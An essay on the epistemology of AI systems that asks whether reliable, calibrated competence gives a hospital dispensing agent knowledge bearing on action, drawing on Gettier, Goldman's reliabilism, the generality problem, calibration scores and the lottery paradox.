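# Does Reliable Competence Give AI Systems Knowledge That Bears on Action?

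## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI system knows something?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what it takes to know something and how knowing differs from guessing well. It has mostly dealt with human knowledge, but philosophers and computer scientists now ask the same questions about AI systems. They ask chiefly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of these systems reliably give true answers across a whole field, and state a confidence that matches how often they are right. One question is whether such a system knows its subject. Another is whether that knowledge, if the system has it, would bear on what the system does, since a system might answer well without acting well, or the reverse.

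The everyday standard for knowledge is often low. If someone asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may simply be the number who reply "Vienna", whatever their grounds. The example is John Hawthorne's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), some epistemologists take cases like it to show that "know" has a lightweight sense, which requires only true belief. Most of them also recognise a stronger sense, which is the one theories of knowledge are about. In the lightweight sense, language models have known a great deal for years, if they believe anything at all.

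### A dispensing agent

A language model on its own produces text, which a person reads and may or may not act on. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools or an environment, so that other software carries out its outputs as actions. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how such agents fail, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task, reasons if necessary, calls a tool, gets a response from the environment, and repeats the process until it stops. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents more strictly, as systems that have goals, perceive, decide, act and, most importantly, learn from experience. A system can run the cycle in *Aegis* without learning from it, so the two descriptions do not cover exactly the same systems. Neither settles whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense.

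Suppose a hospital installs an AI agent in its pharmacy. When a doctor orders a drug for a patient, the agent reads the patient's record, checks the other medicines on it, and judges that the drug is safe for this patient, stating 95% confidence. It can then release the drug to the ward or refer the case to a human pharmacist. Releasing an unsafe drug may injure the patient, while referring a safe one takes the pharmacist's time and keeps the patient waiting. Suppose also that about 95% of the drugs the agent called safe with this confidence in the past proved safe.

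The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the first American pilot programme to let an AI system prescribe medication without a doctor's oversight, and on physicians' warnings about it. The system, a chatbot called Doctronic, renews prescriptions. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), it reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or, if the case is uncertain, passes it to a physician. The pilot covered 190 common medicines and excluded pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the system would handle that class by itself. From then on, the arrangement depends on the system's ability to recognise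 uncertain cases.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Whether the dispensing agent knows that this drug is safe for this patient is a question about propositional knowledge, the kind expressed in English with "knows that". "Knows whether" also expresses propositional knowledge, because knowing whether the drug is safe means knowing that it is safe or knowing that it isn't.

Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing a fact. Gilbert Ryle, who brought the distinction into modern philosophy with *The Concept of Mind* (1949), denied that knowing how consists in knowing truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and tells her pupil that he could swim that way too. The pupil believes her, and she is right, so he now knows a fact about how he could swim, but he may still drown if thrown into the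 pool. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, often reply that the pupil knows this fact in the wrong way. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing such a fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of representing the task that brings with it the ability to perform it. Critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it should explain.

Ryle also noticed that knowing how comes in degrees. A person can partly know how to play chess, but can't partly know that Ithaca is in New York State. What engineers measure in AI systems looks much more like knowing how, since a test score records a degree of skill at a kind of task, and further training can raise it. We can grant that the dispensing agent has some skill at sorting safe orders from unsafe ones, but it takes a further argument to show that, on a particular occasion, the agent knows that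 this drug is safe for this patient.

### Truth, belief and justification

What would make that claim true? The standard starting point has three parts, which Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out in order to attack. Someone knows a proposition exactly when:

1. the proposition is true;
2. she believes it; and
3. her belief in it is justified.

Philosophers call the view that knowledge is justified true belief the traditional analysis, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that it was ever widely accepted is a convenient fiction. The people who wrote it down were mostly its critics.

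The truth condition rules out false beliefs, however well-founded. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, and if the dispensing agent calls a drug safe when it is dangerous for the patient, the agent did not know it was safe, however good its record. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a tossed coin will land tails does not know it, even if the coin does land tails. A person can be justified in this sense without having defended the belief to anyone. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though they would struggle to defend that belief.

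Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on states internal to the subject, such as the evidence she has. Externalists allow other factors to count, and reliabilists in particular look at how often the process that produced the belief yields true beliefs. The dispute matters more for machines than for people, because a hospital can inspect the dispensing agent's track record far more easily than it can establish what grounds, if any, the agent has.

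Gettier objected that a belief can meet all three conditions and still not be knowledge. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but it is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are his own, which he never counted.

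The dispensing agent could be in the same position. Suppose the hospital's database has swapped two patients' blood tests. The agent reads a normal kidney result, concludes that the drug is safe, and is right because the patient's kidneys happen to be normal too. An audit that scored only outcomes would record a success.

Philosophers have proposed many repairs since 1963, some adding a fourth condition and some replacing justification with something else. None has won general acceptance, and Timothy Williamson and others have concluded that knowledge can't be analysed into simpler parts. So there is no agreed set of conditions to test an AI system against. In 1990 Edward Craig asked instead what people need the concept of knowledge for, and answered that they use it to identify reliable informants. By that standard the dispensing agent has a fair claim to know. But an informant only has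 to be right and leaves the action to whoever asked, while the dispensing agent can release the drug itself.

### Belief and credence

Of the three conditions, belief raises the most obvious doubt about machines. The traditional analysis requires outright belief, which is stronger than thinking something likely. A spectator who thinks the home team is likely to win, but could well lose, does not believe outright that it will win. Outright belief is closer to being sure, or to having settled the question. A credence, by contrast, is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

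The dispensing agent's "95%" is a piece of text, not itself a credence or an outright belief. It may report a credence of 0.95, if the agent has credences and reports them accurately, but an agent with that credence may or may not also have an outright belief.

A few philosophers deny that knowing requires believing. Colin Radford (1966) described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other questions right too. Radford held that Albert does not believe his answer but still knows the date, since he evidently learned it once and never forgot it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he lacks the confidence needed for knowledge. The same dispute can arise over a language model that answers correctly while expressing little confidence.

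*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests language models for lying, which requires assuming that they have beliefs, but it acknowledges that whether they do is still debated. One approach, interpretationism, ties belief to prediction. It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built a test based on this idea. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and asked each model sixteen questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, with the stakes sometimes described as a bet or as how bad each of the two possible errors would be.

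They then tried to account for all sixteen answers with a single number per case, interpreted as the model's credence. They inferred this number from the model's probability statements and used it to predict its decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability statements. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions changed when equivalent questions were worded differently.

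This is fair evidence that a capable agent's "95%" would be connected to its choices, since the dispensing task also involves one decision and one unknown with two possible values. It is weaker evidence about agents that work through long chains of steps, which Smolin and Wilder did not test, and they accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still withhold the word "belief". They also ran into a puzzle about what would hold the belief. When they had two of the models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. If anything there has a belief, it may be the particular run, with its text so far, rather than the model itself.

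Credences should also respond to evidence, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found more mixed results on this. The language models it tested were confident and accurate when given true evidence. They responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence when it should have had no effect.

### Guiding, motivating and licensing

Even if the dispensing agent knows that the drug is safe, we still need to ask how that knowledge bears on releasing it. Knowledge can bear on action in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

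Knowledge *guides* action when the state of knowing causes and shapes what its owner does. A person's knowledge can guide her without her stating it to herself. In Carl Ginet's example (1975), someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, acting on her knowledge that this will open it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes something similar when it argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, roughly an internal structure that causes and explains a pattern of behaviour. The test for the dispensing agent is whether it would have referred the case if it had judged the drug unsafe and everything else had been the same.

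Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for that test. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of the language models' new choices. But the attribute a language model named matched the one the statistical model identified as most important only 61% of the time. Some of that mismatch may come from the statistical model, which is itself a reconstruction.

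Knowledge *motivates* action when it moves its owner to act. Plain factual knowledge seems not to do this by itself. Knowing that a drug is safe does not move someone to release it if they don't care about the patient, just as a map guides a driver without making her want to arrive. Knowledge that one ought to release the drug is a harder case, because it sounds odd to judge this sincerely and feel no motivation at all. For the dispensing agent, it is unclear what would count as being motivated by knowledge. Its training and instructions cause it to act, and its judgement about safety may only select between two branches of a procedure.

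Knowledge *licenses* an action when it makes the action reasonable. Someone who knows that a drug is safe may properly treat its safety as a reason to release it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a strong proposal, that a person knows something if and only if no weakness in her epistemic position prevents her from properly using it as a reason for action. This is different from legal permission, since Utah could allow Doctronic to renew prescriptions without settling whether a given renewal was reasonable on the information the system had.

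An answer about one of these relations need not settle the others. If an agent skips half the patient's record, judges the drug safe and releases it for that reason, its judgement guides the release but does not license it. If the hospital sends every order for a child to the pharmacist, the agent may judge on excellent grounds that a drug is safe for a particular child and still refer the case. Its judgement would have supported a release but plays no part in the referral. A human pharmacist at the end of a long shift can know that a drug is safe, have every reason to release it, and still leave it in the tray. And a hospital that establishes that the agent's judgements control the release mechanism has learned that they guide action, but it still has to decide whether 95% confidence is enough to release this drug to this patient.

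## Is a reliable process enough for knowledge?

The dispensing agent's best credential is its track record, and reliabilists hold that being right often, in the right way, separates knowledge from luck. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, set out an early version of this idea in a short 1929 note called "Knowledge", before it was known as reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he counted a belief as knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process, though he did not defend the claim in detail. If the agent's "95%" accurately reports a credence of 0.95, the agent is not certain that the drug is safe, so on Ramsey's definition it does not know this, however reliable the process.

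David Armstrong (1973) compared knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. His analysis covers non-inferential beliefs, the ones a person does not reason her way to. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he counts such a belief as knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature. A thermometer has no beliefs, so it has no knowledge. But the comparison suggests that a belief is knowledge because of a connection between the believer and the world, which she need not be able to describe. The dispensing agent fits the analysis badly because it works from a patient's record and 95% is not a guarantee.

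### Goldman's account

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) dropped the guarantee and gave an account of justification rather than knowledge. He took justification to be necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones. Unlike the first group, the second tends to produce true beliefs, so he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. He did not require perfect reliability, and he set no exact threshold because the ordinary concept of justification is vague.

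By a process Goldman meant a procedure that turns certain inputs into beliefs. Some processes, such as reasoning, take other beliefs as inputs, and he called these belief-dependent. Good reasoning from false premises will often lead to false conclusions, so he judged belief-dependent processes by their conditional reliability, which is the proportion of true beliefs they produce when their input beliefs are true. His theory then has two main principles:

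1. If a belief results immediately from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs, it is justified.
2. If a belief results immediately from a belief-dependent process that is at least conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified.

A closing clause adds that no other beliefs are justified, so whether a belief is justified depends on its whole history. When the dispensing agent infers from a normal kidney result that a drug is safe, its conclusion is justified only if the inference is sound and the agent arrived at the kidney result reliably.

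Goldman saw that this was too generous. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are not genuine. Jones ignores them and goes on trusting his memories, which are accurate. Those beliefs come from a reliable process, yet they seem unjustified. So Goldman added a condition, known as a no-defeater clause. The believer must have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led her not to hold the belief if she had used it as well. He meant processes such as recalling evidence she already has and working out what follows from it, not collecting more. If the patient's record includes a nurse's warning that the laboratory mislabelled the blood sample, and the agent ignores it, the agent's belief is unjustified even if the nurse is mistaken.

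Goldman's theory of justification leaves more room for machines than most. He defined a process by its inputs and outputs and did not restrict it to conscious activity. He did not require a believer to know that her belief is justified, to be able to defend it, or even to have anything that could count as a reason. He considered requiring her to have a reliably formed belief about the source of her belief, but rejected this partly because it would leave animals and young children with no justified beliefs. Although he wrote of operations inside an organism, his definition of a process does not depend on biology. The larger obstacle is that the outputs must be beliefs, so someone who doubts that machines have beliefs can accept the whole theory and still deny that it applies to the dispensing agent.

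The theory can also count a belief as justified even when the chain of inferences behind it is unreliable. Suppose an agent reaches its verdict through ten inferences, each 95% reliable, that errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. All ten inferences will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Yet if 95% is reliable enough for each step, Goldman's second principle counts the final belief as justified. He noticed the problem in a footnote and replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking of such chains. That may be enough for everyday human reasoning, but a hospital using such an agent would need a stricter principle.

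A justified true belief can fall short of knowledge for Gettier's reasons even when the whole process is reliable. In the case of the swapped blood tests, the agent's belief was true by luck, even if the hospital's database is usually accurate. Some philosophers handle such cases with a reliability condition on knowledge itself. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) discusses Robert Nozick's version, called sensitivity, which requires that the believer not believe the proposition in the most similar situations where it is false and she uses the same method. The agent fails this test because, if the patient's kidneys had been failing, it would still have read the other patient's normal result and called the drug safe.

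### Norman and Truetemp

Many philosophers think reliability is not enough even for justification. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day, a hunch leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour argued that if Norman also believes he is clairvoyant, he is irrational, because he has no reason to think so. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he should give up his belief that the President is in New York.

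Keith Lehrer's example (1990) is closer to an engineered system. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the brain of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and produces matching thoughts. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. His accuracy comes entirely from someone else's engineering, and he doesn't know the device is there.

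One reliabilist reply, which Goldman developed later, is that people keep rough mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. They reject Norman's belief because clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, even though the story stipulates that it works. This may well explain the reaction to Norman, but it does not show whether the reaction is correct. It also suggests that people's judgements about whether a language model knows something will depend on chatbots' reputation, which can change while the model stays the same.

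Jack Lyons adds a condition about origins. He holds that a non-inferential belief is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system develops through learning together with innate constraints, and its outputs do not come from reasoning the believer can introspect. Truetemp's implant was neither innate nor learned. A trained network comes closer to meeting this condition, at least if its architecture can count as an innate constraint. But Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a member of a naturally clairvoyant species who was born without the power and gained it through exposure to radioactive waste an hour after birth. Her beliefs seem to him just as justified as her relatives'. Other reliabilists ask whether the process belongs to the believer's own abilities, an idea that Ernest Sosa developed into a theory of competence.

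I find the reply from defeat more convincing.

Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his power, because if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his odd hunches kept turning out right. Beddor tests this with a baby Norman, too young to have gathered any such evidence, and is inclined to count the baby's clairvoyant beliefs as justified. Unlike the baby, a language model has probably been trained on many reports that language models confidently make things up. If those reports count as the model's evidence, they give it a reason to doubt its own answers. A hospital could counter that evidence by including the agent's audited error rates in the agent's instructions.

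The reply depends on a sound account of defeat, but Goldman's clause gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose the laboratory answers the nurse's warning with a note saying that she was thinking of another patient. The warning no longer counts against the agent's belief. But trusting the nurse is still a generally reliable process available to the agent, and using it would still have led the agent to give up the belief, so the clause wrongly implies that the belief is unjustified. Beddor makes this objection using the example of a museum visitor who hears two conflicting reports about the colour of a sculpture.

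Another objection is that reliability is not even necessary. In the new evil demon problem, a demon gives someone experiences just like ours, all of them false. Her perception is unreliable, yet she seems as justified in her beliefs as we are. The dispensing agent would be in a similar position if engineers tested it on realistic records of patients who don't exist. Some reliabilists answer that a process should be judged by how it performs in normal conditions, meaning those in which it can fulfil its function. For the agent, these would be the conditions in a working hospital, which its designers built it for.

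### Which process?

Reliabilism assumes that we can single out the process that produced a belief. Conee and Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliabilists have not justified this assumption. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree nearby. The particular sequence of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and this sequence belongs to countless types, including seeing, identifying trees by leaf shape, and forming beliefs indoors. These types differ in reliability, so reliabilists can't determine whether Smith's belief was reliably formed until they specify which type counts.

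The dispensing agent has the same problem. Suppose the hospital's doctors prescribe the drug often, but rarely to patients on dialysis, and this patient is on dialysis. The agent classifies the drug as safe for her. That output belongs to all of the following types, with success rates invented for illustration.

| Type of process | Right answers (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Answering any question, including questions about dosage and diagnosis | 70% |
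| Judging drugs that are common in the hospital | 95% |
| Judging drugs that are rare among dialysis patients | 60% |
| Answering this exact prompt, run again many times | 99% |

If justification requires 90% reliability, the agent's belief is justified under two of these descriptions and unjustified under the other two. The hospital could also group answers by stated confidence, as calibration tests do, and get a fifth figure.

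The 99% is the least informative of the four. Suppose the drug is safe and the model, which chooses its words partly by chance, answers "safe" in 990 of 1,000 runs. If the drug had been unsafe for a reason missing from the record, the model would have received the same prompt and given the same answers, but only 1% of them would have been correct. Resampling measures how stable an answer is, not how well it tracks the patient's condition. Goldman had already warned that a process type narrow enough to have only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

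Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general principle, since choosing process types case by case to fit our intuitions explains nothing. It must also give plausible verdicts and remain reliabilist, which rules out sorting processes by whether they use good or bad evidence. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

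Goldman suggested that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs about any subject. This works well enough for human faculties such as memory. But the dispensing agent uses the same network for every subject, so the restriction seems to exclude the types defined by drugs and patients and leave only the overall reliability of 70%. The agent would then be unjustified even about the drugs it judges most reliably.

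Another approach is to use the types that ordinary people pick out. The philosopher Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. Beddor reports that more than half of the participants chose the same verb for twelve of the sixteen prompts, and that their ratings of reliability correlated with other participants' ratings of justification. But people have a lifetime of practice describing how other people find things out. They would probably agree less about a network, and a verb such as "worked out" probably wouldn't settle whether to use the 95% or the 60%.

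James Beebe (2004) proposed a statistical method, which is the easiest to apply to software. It starts with the broadest type that uses the same information-processing algorithm, then splits that type by every factor that affects the success rate until none is left. For a trained network, engineers can specify the algorithm exactly, at least at the level of its calculations, and take the statistics from the hospital's logs. The method would reject the 70% figure, because the drug and the patient both affect accuracy. But it is hard to know when to stop splitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the method either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The second problem arises here because some combination of details will separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, and splitting by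 it leaves groups that are 100% right or 100% wrong.

Lyons also uses algorithms to distinguish processes, but adds only the psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. For a language model, the length of the patient's record might be such a variable. Cognitive science has already distinguished many human processes, such as recognising faces and recognising other objects. Researchers have no comparably settled list for trained networks, so the proposal is still a research programme for these systems, and the hospital could not yet use it as a rule.

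The narrowest causal types are, by contrast, easy to find in a network, because engineers can record every intermediate calculation, but they are a poor guide to justification. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who identifies an elm by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six and getting nine, which he takes to be the magic number for elms. Only elms have that many notches, so a type defined by exactly what caused his belief is perfectly reliable. By that standard, his numerology justifies his belief as well as a botanist's expertise would. A network that classified drugs as safe because of irrelevant formatting in their records could likewise count as justified, as long as the formatting happened to correlate with safety.

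Juan Comesaña (2006) replied that reliabilism's critics have this problem too. Everyone needs to distinguish having good evidence from basing a belief on it, and any account of basing faces a similar choice of types. If critics may take basing for granted, so may reliabilists, who can then define the relevant type as believing this proposition on the basis of this evidence. This reply applies only in part to the agent. Engineers can change the kidney result and see whether the agent's verdict changes, which is better evidence of basing than the reasons the agent states. But causal influence may not amount to basing, and none of the four figures measures the success rate of the resulting type. To estimate that rate, the hospital would have to find many patients who share the relevant evidence and count how many could safely take the drug.

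Mark Heller's solution (1995) appeals to context. Conee and Feldman compare it to the way "small" depends on what we are comparing, since a small elephant is not a small animal. On Heller's view, "reliable" also depends on context, and the concerns of the person making the judgement determine which type of process is relevant. This view can be applied to a network because it requires no facts about the network's internals. A manager choosing a general assistant may care about the 70%, and a pharmacist with a dialysis patient may care about the 60%. The drawback is that one of them can say the agent knows something and the other can deny it without either being wrong, and neither learns anything more about the agent.

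In *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Baker-Hytch argues that when a belief comes from a complex inference to the best explanation, no type of process gives the right verdict. A judgement that weighs a dozen entries in a medical record may well be such a case. If so, good success rates can still support the claim that the agent knows this drug is safe, but they are not enough to establish it.

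### The system's knowledge and the user's trust

A hospital may not need to decide whether a reliable process gives its AI agent knowledge. The pharmacist who reads the agent's verdict needs to decide whether she is justified in believing it. She can ask the same question about a pocket calculator's answer, even though the calculator has no beliefs to justify.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, address this question for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who lacks access to the steps that justify its result and cannot check them all. A programmer who understands the circuits can follow a program that prints "hello world", but no one can follow every step of a large simulation. If justification required following the steps, scientists would not be justified in believing most of what their computers produce. Durán and Formanek reply with computational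 reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing the results if the computational process is reliable. They name four grounds for thinking it reliable, all outside the process itself: verification and validation, tests of whether results survive changes in the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

Durán extended the view to algorithms more generally in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which calls such grounds reliability indicators. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists his three kinds: the technical robustness of the algorithm, its basis in scientific theory or expert assessment, and its acceptance by the communities that use it. Acceptance looks the weakest, since a hospital can adopt a system because other hospitals have. The two works interpret reliability differently. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes the view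 as frequentist, which would make reliability a matter of how often the algorithm has been right. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán prefers propensity, meaning how often it would be right over an appropriate range of cases. Propensity suits the pharmacist better because she needs to know about the next patient, who may differ from the agent's past patients.

The indicators also have to be independent of the agent. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time the gauge reads "full", she notes the reading and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is accurate. Her check could not have revealed an error, because she relied on the gauge to tell her how full the tank was. A hospital would risk the same mistake if it audited the agent by asking it to review its own past decisions.

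Computational reliabilism leaves open whether the system itself knows anything. The pharmacist can be justified in relying on an agent that has no beliefs. Conversely, even if the agent knows that the drug is safe, a pharmacist with good but misleading evidence that the agent is faulty should not take its word. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives the user a defeasible reason (one that new information can outweigh) to treat an output as an admissible input to action and further deliberation.

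The generality problem is also less severe for the user, because computational reliabilism assesses a process for a particular task, and the user can say what the task is, though she still has to describe it well. Utah plans to have doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which makes the class of medicine the relevant type. If patients with some complicating condition made up 2% of those cases, the doctors would see about five of them in each class, too few to tell reliably whether the system was right about such patients 95% of the time or 60%.

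## Does good calibration amount to knowledge?

About 95% of the drugs that the dispensing agent called safe with 95% confidence proved safe. This match between stated confidence and frequency of being right is calibration. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

In words, a proportion c of the answers it gives with confidence c are correct.

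Real systems only approximate this, and engineers often measure the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a system's N answers into bins by stated confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin j by the number of answers n_j in it:

ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |accuracy_j − confidence_j|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is best, but wide bins can hide large errors. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and 50% confidence to each of another 100, of which 90 are right. If all 200 go into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.4.

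The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Squaring the distance gives forecasters a reason to report their real credences. A forecaster whose real credence is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%. If the score used plain distance, she would expect 0.42 for 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credences.

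### Two models with the same calibration

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 700 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1,000 | 700 |
| B | 95% | 500 | 475 |
| B | 45% | 500 | 225 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B scores 0.0475 on its confident answers and 0.2475 on the others, which averages 0.1475. B does better because it discriminates, giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Someone using B can accept the 500 confident answers, which include 25 errors, and check the rest, while someone using A must check everything or accept 300 errors.

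Even B's 95% is a poor guide to how reliable a particular answer is. Suppose 50 of its 500 confident answers concern patients on dialysis, and only 30 of those are right. If 445 of the other 450 are right, B is right 60% of the time for patients on dialysis and about 99% of the time for the others. B is still perfectly calibrated, because 475 of the 500 answers, or 95%, are right.

### The lottery problem

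Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Before the draw, a model assigns each ticket a 99.9% chance of losing. 999 of them lose, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of about 0.001 is far better than B's. (The score is low because the questions are easy. The model doesn't discriminate between tickets at all.) Yet the model doesn't seem to know that any particular ticket will lose. Someone who later reads the winning number in a newspaper does seem to know that her ticket lost, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a thousand. So low confidence apparently isn't what keeps the model from knowing.

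There is also a more formal reason to deny that the system knows a ticket will lose. Anyone who knew, for each of the 999 losing tickets, that it would lose could deduce the winner before the draw.

The difficulty extends beyond lotteries, because most everyday knowledge seems to involve a small risk of error, and small risks add up. If a thousand independent claims each have a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. It can then seem that either we know very little or we can't always extend our knowledge by deduction. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) rejects both options. He holds that knowledge requires safety, roughly that the believer could not easily have been wrong, and he measures "easily" by how close the possibilities of error are to the actual situation, not by how probable they are. A draw in which the ticket wins differs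 from the actual one only in how a few balls fall, so the belief that the ticket will lose is unsafe, however probable a loss is. Williamson also accepts the surprising converse, that in extreme cases people know truths that are objectively improbable.

The dispensing agent's 95% could resemble either the lottery case or the newspaper case. If 95% of all orders in the hospital are safe and the agent says "95%" every time, it is only reporting the base rate. If it reads the patient's kidney result and would have given a different verdict had the kidneys been failing, it has evidence about this patient. Its calibration curve could be the same in both cases. Even if it reads the kidney result, it could easily have been wrong here if its errors occur with patients very like this one.

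### Reliability for credences

Perhaps outright knowledge is the wrong standard for a system that reports degrees of confidence. A credence of 0.95 that a drug is safe might be justified even if the system doesn't know that the drug is safe. But reliabilists can't apply their account of justified belief to credences without changing it, because they judge a process by how many of its beliefs are true, and a credence of 0.95 is neither true nor false.

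Dunn proposes in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* that the reliability of a process is its calibration. He takes the idea from Frank Ramsey, who suggested judging a habit by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth. To exclude luck, Dunn counts the credences the process would produce in nearby situations as well as those it actually produces.

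Dunn has a good argument against the obvious alternative, the Brier score. Suppose one process detects a blue patch in a tree and produces a credence of 0.6 that a blue jay is there, when one is there 95% of the time. Another process detects a red patch and produces a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, and one is there 70% of the time, since red patches are sometimes berries. The cardinal process makes the best use of its evidence, while the blue jay process badly understates what its evidence supports. Yet the blue jay process gets the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, because its question is easier. A hospital that used Brier scores to compare agents on different wards could likewise favor an agent that used its evidence worse but had easier cases.

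Dunn's own proposal has trouble with a case much like that of the two models. One process gives a credence of 0.7 that a finger is broken whenever it is swollen. Another also considers pain, and gives 0.9 if there is a lot and 0.5 if there is little. If these figures match stable frequencies, the two processes are equally reliable on his account, though any doctor would prefer the one that considers pain. Dunn accepts that they are equally reliable, but says the better process has a different virtue. He measures this virtue by the process's refinement, which is the part of the Brier score left after subtracting the part due to miscalibration. He adds that a doctor who could use either process would be more justified in using the one that takes in more evidence. Dunn's use of "reliable" is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that calibration does not determine how well justified a credence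 is.

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, rejects calibration as a sufficient condition for justification. He imagines a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city. She announces a 20% chance of rain every day without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated, but if she has strong evidence that it will rain on Wednesday and ignores it, her credence for Wednesday is unjustified. On Tang's account, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if and only if:

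1. it is based on some ground, and the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that the credence is based on that ground, is approximately x; and
2. the believer has no more inclusive ground on which that probability would not be approximately x.

He defines objective probability as the frequency of truth across hypothetical cases of the same kind. His second condition gives the right result for B's dialysis patients. If the record shows that the patient is on dialysis, the agent has a more inclusive ground, on which the frequency of truth is 60%, so its 95% confidence is unjustified even though its confident answers as a whole are calibrated.

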